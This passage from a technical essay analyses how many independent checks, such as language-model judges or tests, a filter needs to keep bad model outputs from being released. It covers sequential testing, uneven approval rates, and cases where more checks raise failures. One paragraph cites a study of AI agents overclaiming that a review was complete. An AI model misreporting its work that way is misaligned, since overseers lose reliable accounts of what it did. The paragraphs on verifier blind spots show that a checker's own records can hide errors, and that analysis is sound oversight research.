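3. Each check on a bad output lowers the score by D(a_b||a_g) on average, which is 0.59 on the maths task. The score reaches −B after a roughly constant number of checks, however high A is.
4. Making the filter stricter by raising A therefore adds checks almost only to outputs that the filter will release.

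For a strict filter, then,

```
cost per release ≈ c × ln(1/p_b) / D(a_g||a_b) + a constant
−ln(failure rate) / cost  →  D(a_g||a_b) / c
```

A poor generator still increases the constant, because the filter must generate and discard more outputs for each release. But a poor generator no longer adds to the work needed for each further tenfold cut in failures.

No other stopping rule achieves a better slope with the same checks. Wald's identity equates the expected total of a randomly stopped sum with the expected number of terms times the average term, so the expected evidence gathered on a good output is its expected number of checks times D(a_g||a_b). Passing good outputs far more often than bad ones requires a minimum of evidence, which gives

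```
v_g / p_g  ≥  (ln(p_g/p_b) − 1) / D(a_g||a_b)
```

Zhao and colleagues use the same identity to prove a lower bound on how many samples an agent needs when it has no verifier.

The k-of-n rule with early stopping falls in between. When k/n is just below a_g, a bad output uses a share (1 − a_g)/(1 − a_b) of the n checks before the filter gives up, which is 34% on the maths task and 6% on the password task. The limiting price of a tenfold cut in the failure rate becomes:

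| | Maths task | Password task |
|---|---|---|
| All n checks run | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| k of n with early stopping | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Sequential test | 1.1 | 2.3 |

On the password task, simple early stopping gets almost all of the gain. The sequential test helps more on the maths task, where a lead of 21 would cut the estimated cost of a one-in-a-trillion failure rate from about 50 to 18.

That estimate again assumes uniform approval rates, and the sequential test depends on this assumption more than a count rule does. Suppose one bad output has an approval rate of 0.6. Its lead tends to grow, so it passes more than half the time, however large a lead the filter requires. A count rule that requires 65% approval would almost certainly reject it once n is large enough. A developer can guard against such outputs by making each rejection count for more than Wald's formula sets, but good outputs then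 need more checks.

### An earlier optimisation with human checkers

Database researchers studied the same problem with paid crowd workers as the checkers. *CrowdScreen* (Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues, 2012) examines how to sort items with yes-or-no questions when workers make mistakes at known rates. It represents every possible rule on a grid, with the number of "no" answers on one axis and "yes" answers on the other. At each point, the rule specifies whether to pass the item, fail it or ask another question.

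The grid works because the chance that an item is good depends only on the two counts, not on the order of the answers or the stopping rule. A rule that always asks n questions ends on a diagonal line of the grid. Stopping once the remaining questions can't change the decision turns the triangle below that line into a rectangle, with the same error at lower cost.

The best rule is usually not a rectangle. In one of their examples, 60% of items are good, workers wrongly approve 20% of bad items and wrongly reject 25% of good ones, and the overall error must stay below 5%. With at most 14 questions per item, the best rectangle averages about 5.6 questions, while a rule with stepped boundaries averages about 3.85. The steps let the rule stop early on a one-sided vote and continue on a close one, much as Wald's test does.

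A linear program can find the optimal rule if the rule may also choose at random whether to continue. Its variables are the numbers of paths that stop or continue at each point. Parameswaran and colleagues count wrongly passed and wrongly failed items as equal errors and do not replace failed items, so their optimal rules are not optimal for the filter. The program is easy to adapt by fixing the expected number of releases at one, capping the expected number of bad ones, and minimising the combined cost of attempts and checks.

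Computing time limited their best algorithms to about 15 questions per item, which is too few to reach very low failure rates with mediocre checkers. Groz, Levin and colleagues (2016) developed a faster algorithm for that case in *Filtering With the Crowd*. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* applies Wald's test itself to labels from crowd workers.

### Which check to run first

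Checks can differ enormously in price. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports that a small language model judging mathematics answers took 3.16 seconds per call, about 10,000 times as long as comparing the answer with a key. If every check must approve, the order does not affect which outputs pass, but it does affect the cost. For two checks, the first one should be the one with the smaller value of

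```
price of the check / share of outputs it rejects
```

A maths checker that costs 0.293 and rejects 60% of outputs has a cost-to-rejection ratio of 0.49. A program that costs 0.001 and rejects 5% has a ratio of 0.02, so it should go first even though it catches little. With more than two checks, the rejection shares should be measured on outputs that passed the earlier checks, since those are better than average. *Combining Crowd and Machines for Multi-predicate Item Screening* (2019) compares ordering checks to choosing which condition a database should test first, and its method updates the estimates as results arrive.

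At equal prices the formula puts the strictest check first, but a different order can be better for a test that keeps a score. For example, a lenient checker might approve 99% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones, while a strict one approves 50% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones. The lenient checker exposes bad outputs about 2.5 times as fast (1.61 units of evidence per check against 0.64), and the strict one confirms good outputs faster by the same factor. When generation is expensive, starting with the lenient checker and switching to the strict one once an output looks promising probably makes sense. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) studies such choices for language models, with a policy that can switch models as evidence accumulates and is optimal in the limit.

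Another design saves an expensive check for the unclear cases. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026), the system picks one of several verifiers to score a response. It accepts responses with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to a costly but reliable oracle. It also sends the oracle a random sample of the clear cases, and uses the answers to adjust the score cutoffs and learn which verifier to prefer.

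### The delay

Running the checks one at a time takes longer, because twenty checks run in parallel finish in about the time of one. The 12-of-20 rule needs 2.8 attempts per release on average, which takes about three rounds of parallel checks or 37 checks in sequence. At 3.16 seconds per check, that is about nine seconds in parallel and two minutes in sequence, not counting generation.

Running the checks in batches is a compromise between running them one at a time and running them all at once. The filter can run 12 checks at once, then run the other eight only if the first batch doesn't decide the verdict. The first batch rejects 78% of bad outputs.

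| Schedule on the maths task | Cost per release | Rounds of checks per release |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20, all at once | 19.3 | 2.8 |
| 12 of 20, in batches of 12 and 8 | 16.1 | 4.2 |
| 12 of 20, one at a time | 13.7 | 37 |
| Lead of 7 or −2, one at a time | 9.2 | 21 |

Running the checks in two batches achieves more than half of the saving from early stopping and adds little delay. For crowd workers, Parameswaran and colleagues suggest processing the answers in a batch as they arrive and cancelling outstanding questions once the verdict is settled. With language models, the saving from cancelling depends on how far the cancelled checks have already run. A developer who needs both speed and low cost can also generate several outputs at once and run each output's checks one at a time, though this wastes some work on outputs that turn out to be unnecessary.

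## The limit when outputs differ in how often they are approved

The calculations so far assume that checkers are equally likely to approve any bad output, but in practice this likelihood varies. A chatbot fails whether it prints the whole password or only hints at the first letter, but checkers will probably catch the first failure more often.

Watts and Sokol allow for this in their second estimator. They take a sample of M outputs, label each one good or bad, run 50 checks on each, and record a separate approval rate a_j for output j. Putting a_j into the binomial formula gives that output's own pass probability, p_j. Then

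```
failure rate      = (sum of p_j over bad outputs) / (sum of p_j over all outputs)
cost per release  = (1 + n × c) / (average of p_j over all outputs)
```

The checks on any one output are still independent of one another. The only change is that outputs may now differ.

### Why average rates flatter the filter

A made-up generator shows how much this matters. Its proposals fall into four groups:

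| Group | Share of proposals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Good, ordinary | 70% | 0.95 |
| Good, unusual | 10% | 0.6 |
| Bad, obvious | 15% | 0.1 |
| Bad, convincing | 5% | 0.7 |

The averages look excellent: a_g is 0.906, a_b is 0.25 and b is 0.2. For a single check, the averages give exactly the right failure rate. With more checks they go badly wrong, as the results under unanimity show:

| Unanimous checks | Failure rate predicted from averages | Actual failure rate | Convincing share of bad releases |
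|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 70% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 1.5% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 300 | almost 100% |

The first check removes most of the obvious bad outputs, so the bad outputs that reach the second check are mostly convincing, and the average approval rate of 0.25 no longer describes them. The first approval multiplies the odds that an output is good by 3.6, the second by 1.8, and each one after the third by only about 1.35, which is close to 0.95/0.7. Zhao and colleagues therefore state their geometric law for unanimous checks only for checkers whose error rates don't depend on the output's content.

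Failure rates estimated from average approval rates are still far too low when the threshold is lowered. If release requires 17 approvals out of 20, the estimate is one bad release in 120 million, but the actual figure is one in 130.

Average rates give better estimates of cost, though these can be too low or too high. In 2024 Watts and Sokol wrote in one place that average rates underestimate the cost and in another that they slightly overestimate it. If a check costs half as much as a generation, the 17-of-20 rule costs as much as 15.8 generations per release, and average rates give 15.5. Requiring ten unanimous approvals costs 14.2, but average rates give 20.1, because ordinary good outputs pass a strict rule much more often than an output with the average rate would.

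### The measured price of a tenfold cut

When approval rates differed between outputs, Watts and Sokol again found a nearly straight frontier, apart from the first few pairs at low cost. But the line is much flatter than when all outputs share the same rates, so each tenfold cut in failures adds more to the cost.

| | Average rates | Output-specific rates |
|---|---|---|
| Maths task, tenfold cut | 3.84 | 9.91 |
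| Password task, tenfold cut | 3.52 | 13.4 |
| Maths task, one failure in a trillion | 50 | 109 |
| Password task, one failure in a trillion | 41 | 160 |

All four rows give costs in units of one generation. Using output-specific approval rates instead of average rates raises the cost of a tenfold cut in failure rate 2.6-fold on the maths task and 3.8-fold on the password task. As a result, the password task costs slightly less to filter than the maths task under average rates but more under output-specific rates.

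Iyengar found a similar error from averaging over requests. Using a pool of eight language-model judges, Iyengar measured how much a majority vote of nine judge calls improves on a single call. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the system could draw 64 answers. The forecast from pooled judge rates was 10.0 points, because it did not account for how judges' error rates vary with question difficulty. When Iyengar instead used the sampled answers' own approval rates, much as the second estimator does, the forecast was 4.6 points.

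### The limit theorem

The straight lines show failures falling exponentially. Watts and Sokol prove in the 2026 version of their paper that this can continue when outputs differ in how often they are approved, provided the output with the highest approval rate is good.

The proof uses a sequence of filters in which n and k grow together linearly, so that k/n approaches a fixed share. Let p₁ be the highest approval rate of any output and p₂ the second highest. If the share is below p₁ but far enough above p₂, the top output nearly always passes, while the probability that any other output passes shrinks exponentially as n grows. In the limit, the filter releases only the top output, which is good, so the failure rate goes to zero. The cost grows only in proportion to n.

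The argument is sound in outline, but the printed statement needs two corrections. It defines P_output as the chance that a release is the top output, and then claims that for some positive constant δ

```
ln(1 / P_output) ≥ δ × cost        (as printed)
```

for all sufficiently large filters. This cannot be true. P_output approaches 1, so the left side approaches zero while the cost grows without limit. The quantity that belongs there is 1 − P_output, which the proof itself goes on to use as the failure rate:

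```
ln(1 / (1 − P_output)) ≥ δ × cost        (corrected)
```

The other correction concerns the cost formula. Write γ_i for the chance that the generator proposes output i and p_i for that output's pass probability. The printed formula and the correct one are

```
printed:   (n + c) / (sum of p_i)
correct:   (1 + n × c) / (sum of γ_i × p_i)
```

Without the weights γ_i, the denominator counts how many different outputs can pass instead of measuring how often the generator proposes one. If only 1% of proposals can pass, each release takes 100 attempts, but the printed formula leaves this out. The numerator also has c in the wrong place. Neither error changes the exponential form of the result, because the weights and c are constants, but both change the cost of cutting the failure rate tenfold.

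The corrected theorem is still narrower than it needs to be. It requires a single output with the highest approval rate, so it does not cover two good outputs that tie. It also counts the release of any other output as a failure, even if that output is good. Finally, it requires the threshold share to exceed p₂ by more than necessary. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.7, the proof covers threshold shares between 0.854 and 0.95, although any share above 0.7 works. This extra margin arises because the proof subtracts a term, D(t||p₁), from the exponent. The term would matter if the top output rarely passed, but that output nearly always passes when the threshold share is below p₁. In their discussion, Watts and Sokol give the better condition that some good output has a higher approval rate than every bad one. This held among the sampled outputs in both of their tasks, though no sample can guarantee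 it for every output the generator might produce.

### A shorter argument

The better condition allows a short proof that doesn't treat the top output specially. Let q be the highest approval rate of any bad output. Let t be a threshold share strictly between q and the highest approval rate of any good output, so that release requires k = t × n approvals, rounded up. Let G(t) be the share of all proposals that are good and have approval rates above t.

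A bad output has an approval rate of at most q, so by the Chernoff bound its chance of passing is at most e^(−n × D(t||q)). Bad outputs with approval rates below q pass even less often.

A good output with an approval rate x above t fails with probability at most e^(−n × D(t||x)), which goes to zero. The chance s that an attempt ends in a release is therefore at least about G(t) when n is large. It does not end up much higher, since outputs with approval rates below t almost never pass. (The argument assumes that no sizeable group has an approval rate of exactly t, because about half of such a group would pass.) Putting these together gives

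```
failure rate      ≤ about  b / G(t) × e^(−n × D(t||q))
cost per release  ≈ n × c / G(t)
```

As before, n cancels in the slope:

```
−ln(failure rate) / cost  →  G(t) × D(t||q) / c
```

The argument so far shows only that the filter does at least this well. Showing that it does no better requires a lower bound on how often the most convincing bad outputs pass. Zhu, Li and Hayashi (2022), in *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities*, list a standard one, which says the true probability is at least the Chernoff bound divided by n + 1. This correction is small on a logarithmic scale. With 1,000 checks, t = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the exponent n × D(t||q) is 116, and dividing by n + 1 adds less than 7 to it. The slope is therefore exact whenever a fixed share of proposals has the approval rate q.

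If all good outputs share one approval rate and all bad outputs another, then G(t) is 1 − b and q is a_b. Letting t rise towards a_g gives the earlier formula, (1 − b) × D(a_g||a_b) / c.

### Choosing the threshold share

Raising t increases one factor in the slope, D(t||q), so each check separates the accepted good outputs more sharply from the most convincing bad ones. But it can reduce the other factor, G(t), because good outputs with approval rates below t almost never pass. The filter then has to generate and check more outputs for each release.

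Only a few values of t are worth comparing. Between two neighbouring approval rates of good outputs, raising t increases D(t||q) without changing G(t), so the best t in that range is just below the higher rate. If the generator has only a few groups, the developer can calculate the slope just below each good group's approval rate that exceeds q.

In the four-group example, q is 0.7 and only the ordinary good outputs lie above it. The best t is therefore just below 0.95:

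```
actual slope:         0.70 × D(0.95||0.7) / c     = 0.70 × 0.2005 / c = 0.140 / c
slope from averages:  0.80 × D(0.906||0.25) / c   = 0.80 × 0.972 / c  = 0.778 / c
```

Using average approval rates overstates the limiting slope about 5.5-fold. If a check takes half the resources of a generation, cutting the failure rate tenfold in the limit takes the equivalent of 8.2 generations, whereas average rates predict 1.5. Most of the gap comes from the evidence per check, which drops from 0.97 to 0.20 when the comparison is with convincing bad outputs instead of the average bad output.

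The failure rate still declines exponentially. At the same price per check, requiring 90 approvals out of 100 leaves about one bad release in 9 million, at a cost of 74. As before, a real filter costs more than the limit.

The filter also removes most of the unusual good outputs. They make up an eighth of the good proposals but only about one in 430 of the good releases under the 17-of-20 rule, and with more checks they disappear. Any threshold low enough to let them through would also let through the convincing bad outputs, which are approved more often. The loss doesn't matter if the unusual outputs are just alternative phrasings. But if they are correct answers by an unfamiliar method, or replies to an unusual kind of customer, the filter makes the system less useful as well as more reliable.

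A different mix can favour a lower threshold. Suppose 10% of proposals are good with an approval rate of 0.95, 70% are good with a rate of 0.8, and the most convincing bad outputs have a rate of 0.5. The two candidates are

```
t just below 0.95:   0.10 × D(0.95||0.5) = 0.10 × 0.495 = 0.049
t just below 0.8:    0.80 × D(0.8||0.5)  = 0.80 × 0.193 = 0.154
```

The lower threshold gives three times the slope and keeps both groups of good outputs. The theorem achieves safety by releasing only the output approved most often, which is usually an extreme version of the higher threshold. A chatbot may have thousands of acceptable replies, each with a small chance of being generated, so waiting for one particular reply could take thousands of attempts.

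### What the measured prices reflect

The slope formula also shows how strongly Watts and Sokol's measurements depend on the most convincing bad output in the sample. This dependence makes the second estimator sensitive to luck, because it treats the measured approval rate as the true one. On the maths task, fifty checks measure that rate only to within about six percentage points.

On that task, each checker sees only the problem and the final answer, so all the correct outputs look nearly identical to a checker and should have nearly the same true approval rate. If the 62 wrong outputs also shared a single true rate of 0.206, the one with the most approvals would still get about 17 or 18 out of 50 by chance, and the estimator would put its true rate at about 0.35. The measured rates of the correct outputs would scatter too. Putting this scatter into the slope formula gives a limit of roughly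 9 or 10 generations, close to the 9.91 that Watts and Sokol report.

So the rise from 3.84 to 9.91 may be mostly noise. The wrong answers might well differ in how convincing they are, but the maths figure is weak evidence that they do.

The password figure is much stronger evidence. The checkers read the whole reply in that test, so real differences are likely, and the same kind of noise would produce a limit of only about 5 generations, far below 13.4. If good replies have approval rates of around 0.95, a limit of 13.4 suggests that more than half of the checkers approved at least one of the 11 replies that leaked the password. The result still depends on a handful of replies, and a larger sample could contain one that checkers approve more often.

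### When a bad output has a higher approval rate than the threshold

Everything above requires a threshold share above q. If some bad outputs have approval rates above t, more checks make them more certain to pass. Let B(t) be the share of all proposals that are bad and have approval rates above t. As n grows, the filter releases the proposals above t and discards the rest, so

```
failure rate  →  B(t) / (B(t) + G(t))
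```

A developer can sometimes fix this by raising t. Iyengar gives an example with majority voting, where t is one half. The generator is right 40% of the time. Judges always approve 90% of its correct answers and never approve the other 10%. Among the wrong answers, 60% have an approval rate of 75% and the rest have an approval rate of 5%. With one check, 44% of accepted answers are wrong. With very many checks, majority voting raises this to 50%. A threshold of 80% would instead send the failure rate to zero, because every wrong answer has an approval rate below 80%, while 90% of correct answers would still pass.

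Convincing wrong answers of this kind are common. In Iyengar's data from MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers received approval from at least six of the eight judges. Going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%.

Raising the threshold stops working when the most approved output is bad. Return to the four-group example and change one number, the approval rate of the convincing bad outputs, from 0.7 to 0.97. They are still only 5% of proposals. The limiting failure rate now depends on t as follows:

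| Threshold share t | Groups that pass | Limiting failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.1 and 0.6 | Both good groups, convincing bad | 5.9% |
| Between 0.6 and 0.95 | Ordinary good, convincing bad | 6.7% |
| Between 0.95 and 0.97 | Convincing bad only | 100% |

The lowest figure, 5.9%, is a floor on the failure rate for every n and k. An output with a higher approval rate is at least as likely to reach k approvals, so the convincing bad outputs pass at least as often as any good output, and the ratio of bad to good releases is at least 5 to 80. If a share β of proposals is bad and has higher approval rates than every good output, the failure rate is at least β/(β + 1 − b). A related difficulty arises when approval rates spread continuously up to 1.

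Stricter rules now raise the failure rate. If the developer requires 96% approval, the failure rate is 12% with 100 checks, about 46% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 10,000. With more checks, the filter measures approval rates more accurately, but the outputs it selects are the bad ones. Releases also become expensive, because eventually only one attempt in 20 leads to a release.

Early results may not reveal this limit. With two approvals required out of three, the failure rate is 5.4% if checkers approve 70% of the convincing bad outputs and 6.6% if they approve 97%. A test on 1,000 releases could easily miss that difference, yet more checks can drive failures towards zero at the 70% approval rate but cannot get them below 5.9% at 97%.

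*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point for a system that draws outputs until one scores above a cutoff on some verifier. A k-of-n filter with very many checks works the same way, with the approval rate as the score. If a fixed share of good outputs outscores every bad one, the system in the paper reaches perfect accuracy at a finite cost. In the original four-group example, a cutoff of 0.8 on the exact approval rate would achieve this in 1.43 attempts on average. The k-of-n filter has to estimate that rate from votes, so its failure rate shrinks exponentially with cost but never reaches zero.

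Dorner and colleagues also show that accuracy up to some budget does not determine accuracy beyond it. Without further assumptions about the verifier, the same early measurements are compatible with a final accuracy of either zero or one. On a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found two verifiers that performed alike at small budgets and diverged at larger ones. So a filter's frontier being straight at small budgets is not evidence that it stays straight at larger ones.

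## Bad outputs that almost every check approves

In the examples so far, the most convincing bad outputs had a specific approval rate, such as 0.7, and a developer could set the threshold above it. But approval rates may also range continuously up to 1, with fewer and fewer bad outputs near the top. Some bad outputs then lie above any threshold share below 1, so adding checkers can't bring the failure rate below a certain minimum. Only a rule that requires nearly all checkers to approve can keep lowering the failure rate as n grows. Han worked out how quickly the failure rate falls under the simplest such rule, unanimity.

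### Why later checks remove fewer bad outputs

An output with approval rate a passes n unanimous checks with probability a^n. Averaging over the bad outputs gives their pass probability:

```
p_b = average of a^n over all bad outputs
```

Statisticians call this average the n-th moment of the distribution of approval rates. As in the four-group example, the bad outputs that pass each check tend to be the ones with the highest approval rates.

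The effect is easy to calculate if the approval rates of bad outputs follow a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 with two parameters, u and v. Its density at an approval rate of a is proportional to a^(u − 1) × (1 − a)^(v − 1), and the average rate is u/(u + v). A larger v means that fewer bad outputs have rates close to 1.

The first check approves a bad output with probability u/(u + v). Among the bad outputs that it approves, high approval rates are more common than before. By Bayes' rule, the density for these survivors is the old density multiplied by a, which is again a Beta distribution, with u + 1 in place of u. The second check therefore approves a surviving bad output with probability (u + 1)/(u + v + 1), and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the moment:

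```
p_b = u/(u + v) × (u + 1)/(u + v + 1) × … × (u + n − 1)/(u + v + n − 1)
```

In Han's example, the generator is right half the time and checks approve 30% of bad outputs on average. For now, good outputs always pass. The correlation between two verdicts on the same bad output is 0.3. It would be 0 if all bad outputs had the same approval rate, and 1 if each either always passed or never did. For a Beta distribution this correlation is 1/(u + v + 1), so an average and a correlation of 0.3 give u = 0.7 and v = 1.63.

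| Unanimous checks | Chance that the last check approves a surviving bad output | Failure rate | Failure rate if every bad output had rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 51% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 62% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 74% | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 86% | 1.8% | 0.0006% |

A developer who measured a single check and extrapolated with Aksu's Odds Law would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 20 with five checks and 3,000 with ten. These figures are calculated from an assumed distribution, and Han tested the theory only on simulated verdicts, so the figures illustrate the possible size of the error without measuring it for any real checker.

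### From exponential to power-law decline

When n is large, the product above shrinks like a power of n:

```
p_b ≈ constant × n^(−v)
```

An output with approval rate 1 − x passes all n checks with probability (1 − x)^n, or about e^(−n × x). This is close to 1 if x is much smaller than 1/n and close to 0 if x is much larger, so the bad outputs that pass are roughly those with approval rates above 1 − 1/n. Near an approval rate of 1, the share of bad outputs with rates above 1 − x is proportional to x^v. Setting x to 1/n shows that the share passing all n checks is roughly proportional to n^(−v). Han proves that the same law holds for any distribution with this shape near 1, whatever its shape elsewhere.

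In Han's example, doubling the number of checks eventually divides the failure rate by about 3 (2^1.63). Each further tenfold cut then requires about four times as many checks.

| Target failure rate | Checks if every bad output had rate 0.3 | Checks with Han's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 266 |
| 1 in a million | 12 | about 4,500 |
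| 1 in a trillion | 23 | about 21 million |

Each tenfold cut in the failure rate therefore no longer takes the same number of extra checks, as the earlier estimates assumed. Good outputs always pass in this example, so the filter needs about two attempts per release however large n is, and the number of checks per release grows in proportion to n. Reaching one failure in 100 takes a practical number of checks under either assumption. Reaching one in a trillion takes few checks if all bad outputs have the same approval rate, but an impractical number if some have rates arbitrarily close to 1.

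Lowering the threshold does not help in this example. About 1.5% of the bad outputs have approval rates above 0.9, so a rule that requires 90% approval cannot get the failure rate much below 1.5%.

Han also calculates how many checks are worth buying when each correct release has a fixed value. If that value is 1,000 times the price of a check, the best number is about 15 with Han's distribution and 6 if every bad output has rate 0.3. At a million times the price, the numbers are about 220 and 12. The best number grows like value^(1/(v + 1)) with Han's distribution but only with the logarithm of the value when the rate is shared, so valuable outputs justify far more checks under Han's distribution, even though each check helps less.

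### Errors that always pass

Some bad outputs may have an approval rate of exactly 1. If they make up a share z of all bad outputs, then p_b cannot fall below z, and the earlier floor on the failure rate, β/(β + 1 − b), applies with β = b × z. If half of all proposals are bad and a tenth of those are certain to pass, the floor is 9.1%. The checks can improve the odds that a release is good by at most a factor of 1/z, or 10 in this example. How well they catch the other 90% of bad outputs affects only how quickly the failure rate approaches the floor.

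Bad outputs that pass each check 97% of the time look at first much like bad outputs that always pass. After ten checks, 74% of them have passed every one. After 100 checks, only 5% have, and the failure rate is falling again. With only a few checks, the failure rate can therefore seem to have stopped falling when it is only falling slowly, and telling the difference requires running many more checks on the same outputs.

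The clearest real case is a fixed set of software tests, since a faulty program that passes them once will always pass. Iyengar compared the standard tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with stricter tests for the same problems. The standard tests let through 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs let through had an almost perfect positive correlation with the model's accuracy.

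Language models are less rigid checkers, but repeated calls to one model can come close. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had admitted to leaving a review incomplete. It judged each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 705 of them. In a test on legal documents in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini-3.5-Flash answered the same request twelve times for each of 30 items and never changed an answer, so no vote over its answers could change a decision.

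If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same output, the share of bad outputs that pass every time is a_b. Han cites a measurement in which 14 open models checked their own work and missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they could catch the same errors when these came from an outside source.

The share of bad outputs a checker approves depends on the generator as well as the checker. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check answers to school mathematics problems without seeing the answer key. The answers came from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. GPT-4o-mini approved 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The stronger model made fewer mistakes, but they were subtler. A developer who upgrades the generator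 but keeps the same checkers therefore lowers b and raises a_b, so the old approval rates no longer apply.

A stronger checker helps. When Rajput and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini on harder competition problems, the share of wrong answers that passed fell from 42% to between 5% and 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. If the filter can try again, that is a small drawback compared with the large drop in false approvals. These rates are for a single check and cannot be used to estimate how many of the approved errors would pass every time.

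Errors that always pass also don't show up in the filter's own records. Rajput and colleagues ran a system that released a small generator's answers when its checker approved them and replaced the rest with a stronger model's answers. The system also retrained the generator on those replacements, which made it worse. The error rate estimated from the checker's verdicts stayed near 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The difference showed up only in a comparison with an answer key that the checker had no access to.

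### When extra checks do harm

Good outputs vary too, so their pass probability under unanimity is also an average:

```
p_g = average of a^n over all good outputs
```

The odds that a released output is bad depend on the ratio p_b/p_g. Each further check removes some bad outputs, which lowers those odds, and some good ones, which raises them. The check helps only if it removes a larger fraction of the bad outputs than of the good ones.

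Suppose that approval rates follow one Beta distribution for bad outputs, with parameters u_b and v_b, and another for good outputs, with u_g and v_g. For large n, p_b shrinks like n^(−v_b) and p_g like n^(−v_g), so

```
bad releases : good releases  ≈  constant × n^(v_g − v_b)
```

Han distinguishes three outcomes:

- If v_b is larger than v_g, further checks eventually always help. Bad outputs that pass almost every time are rarer than good outputs that do.
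- If v_b equals v_g, the failure rate levels off above zero.
- If v_b is smaller than v_g, further checks eventually do harm, and the failure rate climbs towards 100%.

The average approval rates do not determine which of these happens. They settle only whether the first check helps.

The failure rate levels off, for example, when v_b = v_g = 1, u_b = 0.5 and u_g = 4. Checks then approve a third of bad outputs and 80% of good ones on average. If half of proposals are bad, the failure rate is 29% after one check and 14% after ten, and it never falls below 11%.

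To find where harm begins, compare the survivors. After j approvals, the next check approves a surviving good output with probability (u_g + j)/(u_g + v_g + j) and a surviving bad one with probability (u_b + j)/(u_b + v_b + j). The check helps as long as the first number is larger. Setting the two equal gives a linear equation, because the j² terms cancel, and its solution is

```
j = (u_b × v_g − u_g × v_b) / (v_b − v_g)
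```

If the first check helps and v_b is smaller than v_g, the best number of unanimous checks is this value rounded up.

Han works an example with the same bad outputs as before (u_b = 0.7, v_b = 1.63) and good outputs with u_g = 8 and v_g = 4. The checks approve 67% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones on average, which is a respectable checker. The formula gives

```
j = (0.7 × 4 − 8 × 1.63) / (1.63 − 4) = 4.3
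```

so five checks are best. The fifth check approves 75.0% of the surviving good outputs and 74.2% of the surviving bad ones, which is barely an improvement. The sixth approves 76.5% of the good and 77.7% of the bad, so it makes the failure rate worse.

| Unanimous checks | Failure rate predicted from averages | Failure rate | Attempts per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 31.0% | 2.1 |
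| 2 | 16.8% | 24.9% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8.3% | 22.4% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 21.3% | 8.7 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 24.9% | 27 |
| 20 | 1 in 8.6 million | 37.7% | 119 |

With 20 checks, the filter makes 119 attempts per release and is less reliable than with one check. In this model, an output with exactly 15 of 20 approvals has a 17% chance of being bad, while one with all 20 has a 38% chance, because good outputs almost never pass all 20 checks.

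Retrying after a rejection does not solve this problem, although Han suggests that it does because wrongly rejecting a good output then only means making another attempt. Retrying does not change the ratio of bad to good outputs among those that pass, so it does not lower the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues, who analyse such a retry loop, note that the odds of a bad release need not fall geometrically once approval rates vary. In Han's example, the odds eventually rise.

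Adding unanimous checks can eventually raise the failure rate even if all good outputs have the same approval rate. Suppose that rate is 0.95, and bad outputs follow Han's distribution. Then p_g shrinks exponentially with n while p_b shrinks only like a power of n, so the failure rate must eventually rise. It falls to 1.7% at 20 checks and reaches its lowest value, 1.5%, at 31, then climbs to 7.6% at 100 checks and 82% at 200. Most filters would use far fewer than 31 checks, but a developer who kept adding unanimous checks to reach a very low failure rate would pass that point.

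Allowing some rejections gives a lower failure rate than requiring unanimity in both examples. With very many checks and a threshold just below 95%, the failure rate in the last example would approach about 0.5%, a third of the lowest rate possible with unanimity. In Han's example, a threshold of 65% would bring the failure rate to about 17.5% with fewer than three attempts per release. With unanimity, the rate there cannot fall below 21.3%, and reaching that level takes nearly nine attempts per release. Neither threshold removes the floor on the failure rate, because some bad outputs have higher approval rates than the good outputs that the filter has to release.

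### When a larger majority lowers precision

Majority rules can also get worse with more checks, and Iyengar gives the exact condition. Call the pass probabilities for one check p_b(1) and p_g(1), and for a majority of n checks p_b(n) and p_g(n). By the odds formula, moving from one check to n raises the failure rate exactly when

```
p_b(n) / p_b(1)  >  p_g(n) / p_g(1)
```

More checks do harm if they raise false approvals by a larger factor than true approvals. The same is true for any other k, because the odds formula does not depend on the approval rule.

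As before, a larger majority vote raises false approvals if enough bad outputs have approval rates above one half. But the failure rate can still fall if true approvals rise by a larger factor. Iyengar shows this with a variant of the earlier majority-vote example that keeps the same wrong answers but has judges approve every correct answer 60% of the time. Going from one check to very many raises false approvals from 47% to 60%, a factor of 1.28, and true approvals from 60% to 100%, a factor of 1.67, so the failure rate falls from 54% to 47%.

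Iyengar tested the condition on published verdicts from eight language-model judges, who had assessed answers by the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each check was a call to one of the eight judges at random, and the filter took the majority of one or nine calls. On MATH-500, the competition problems, the nine-call majority approved more of everything:

| MATH-500 | One call | Majority of nine | Factor |
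|---|---|---|---|
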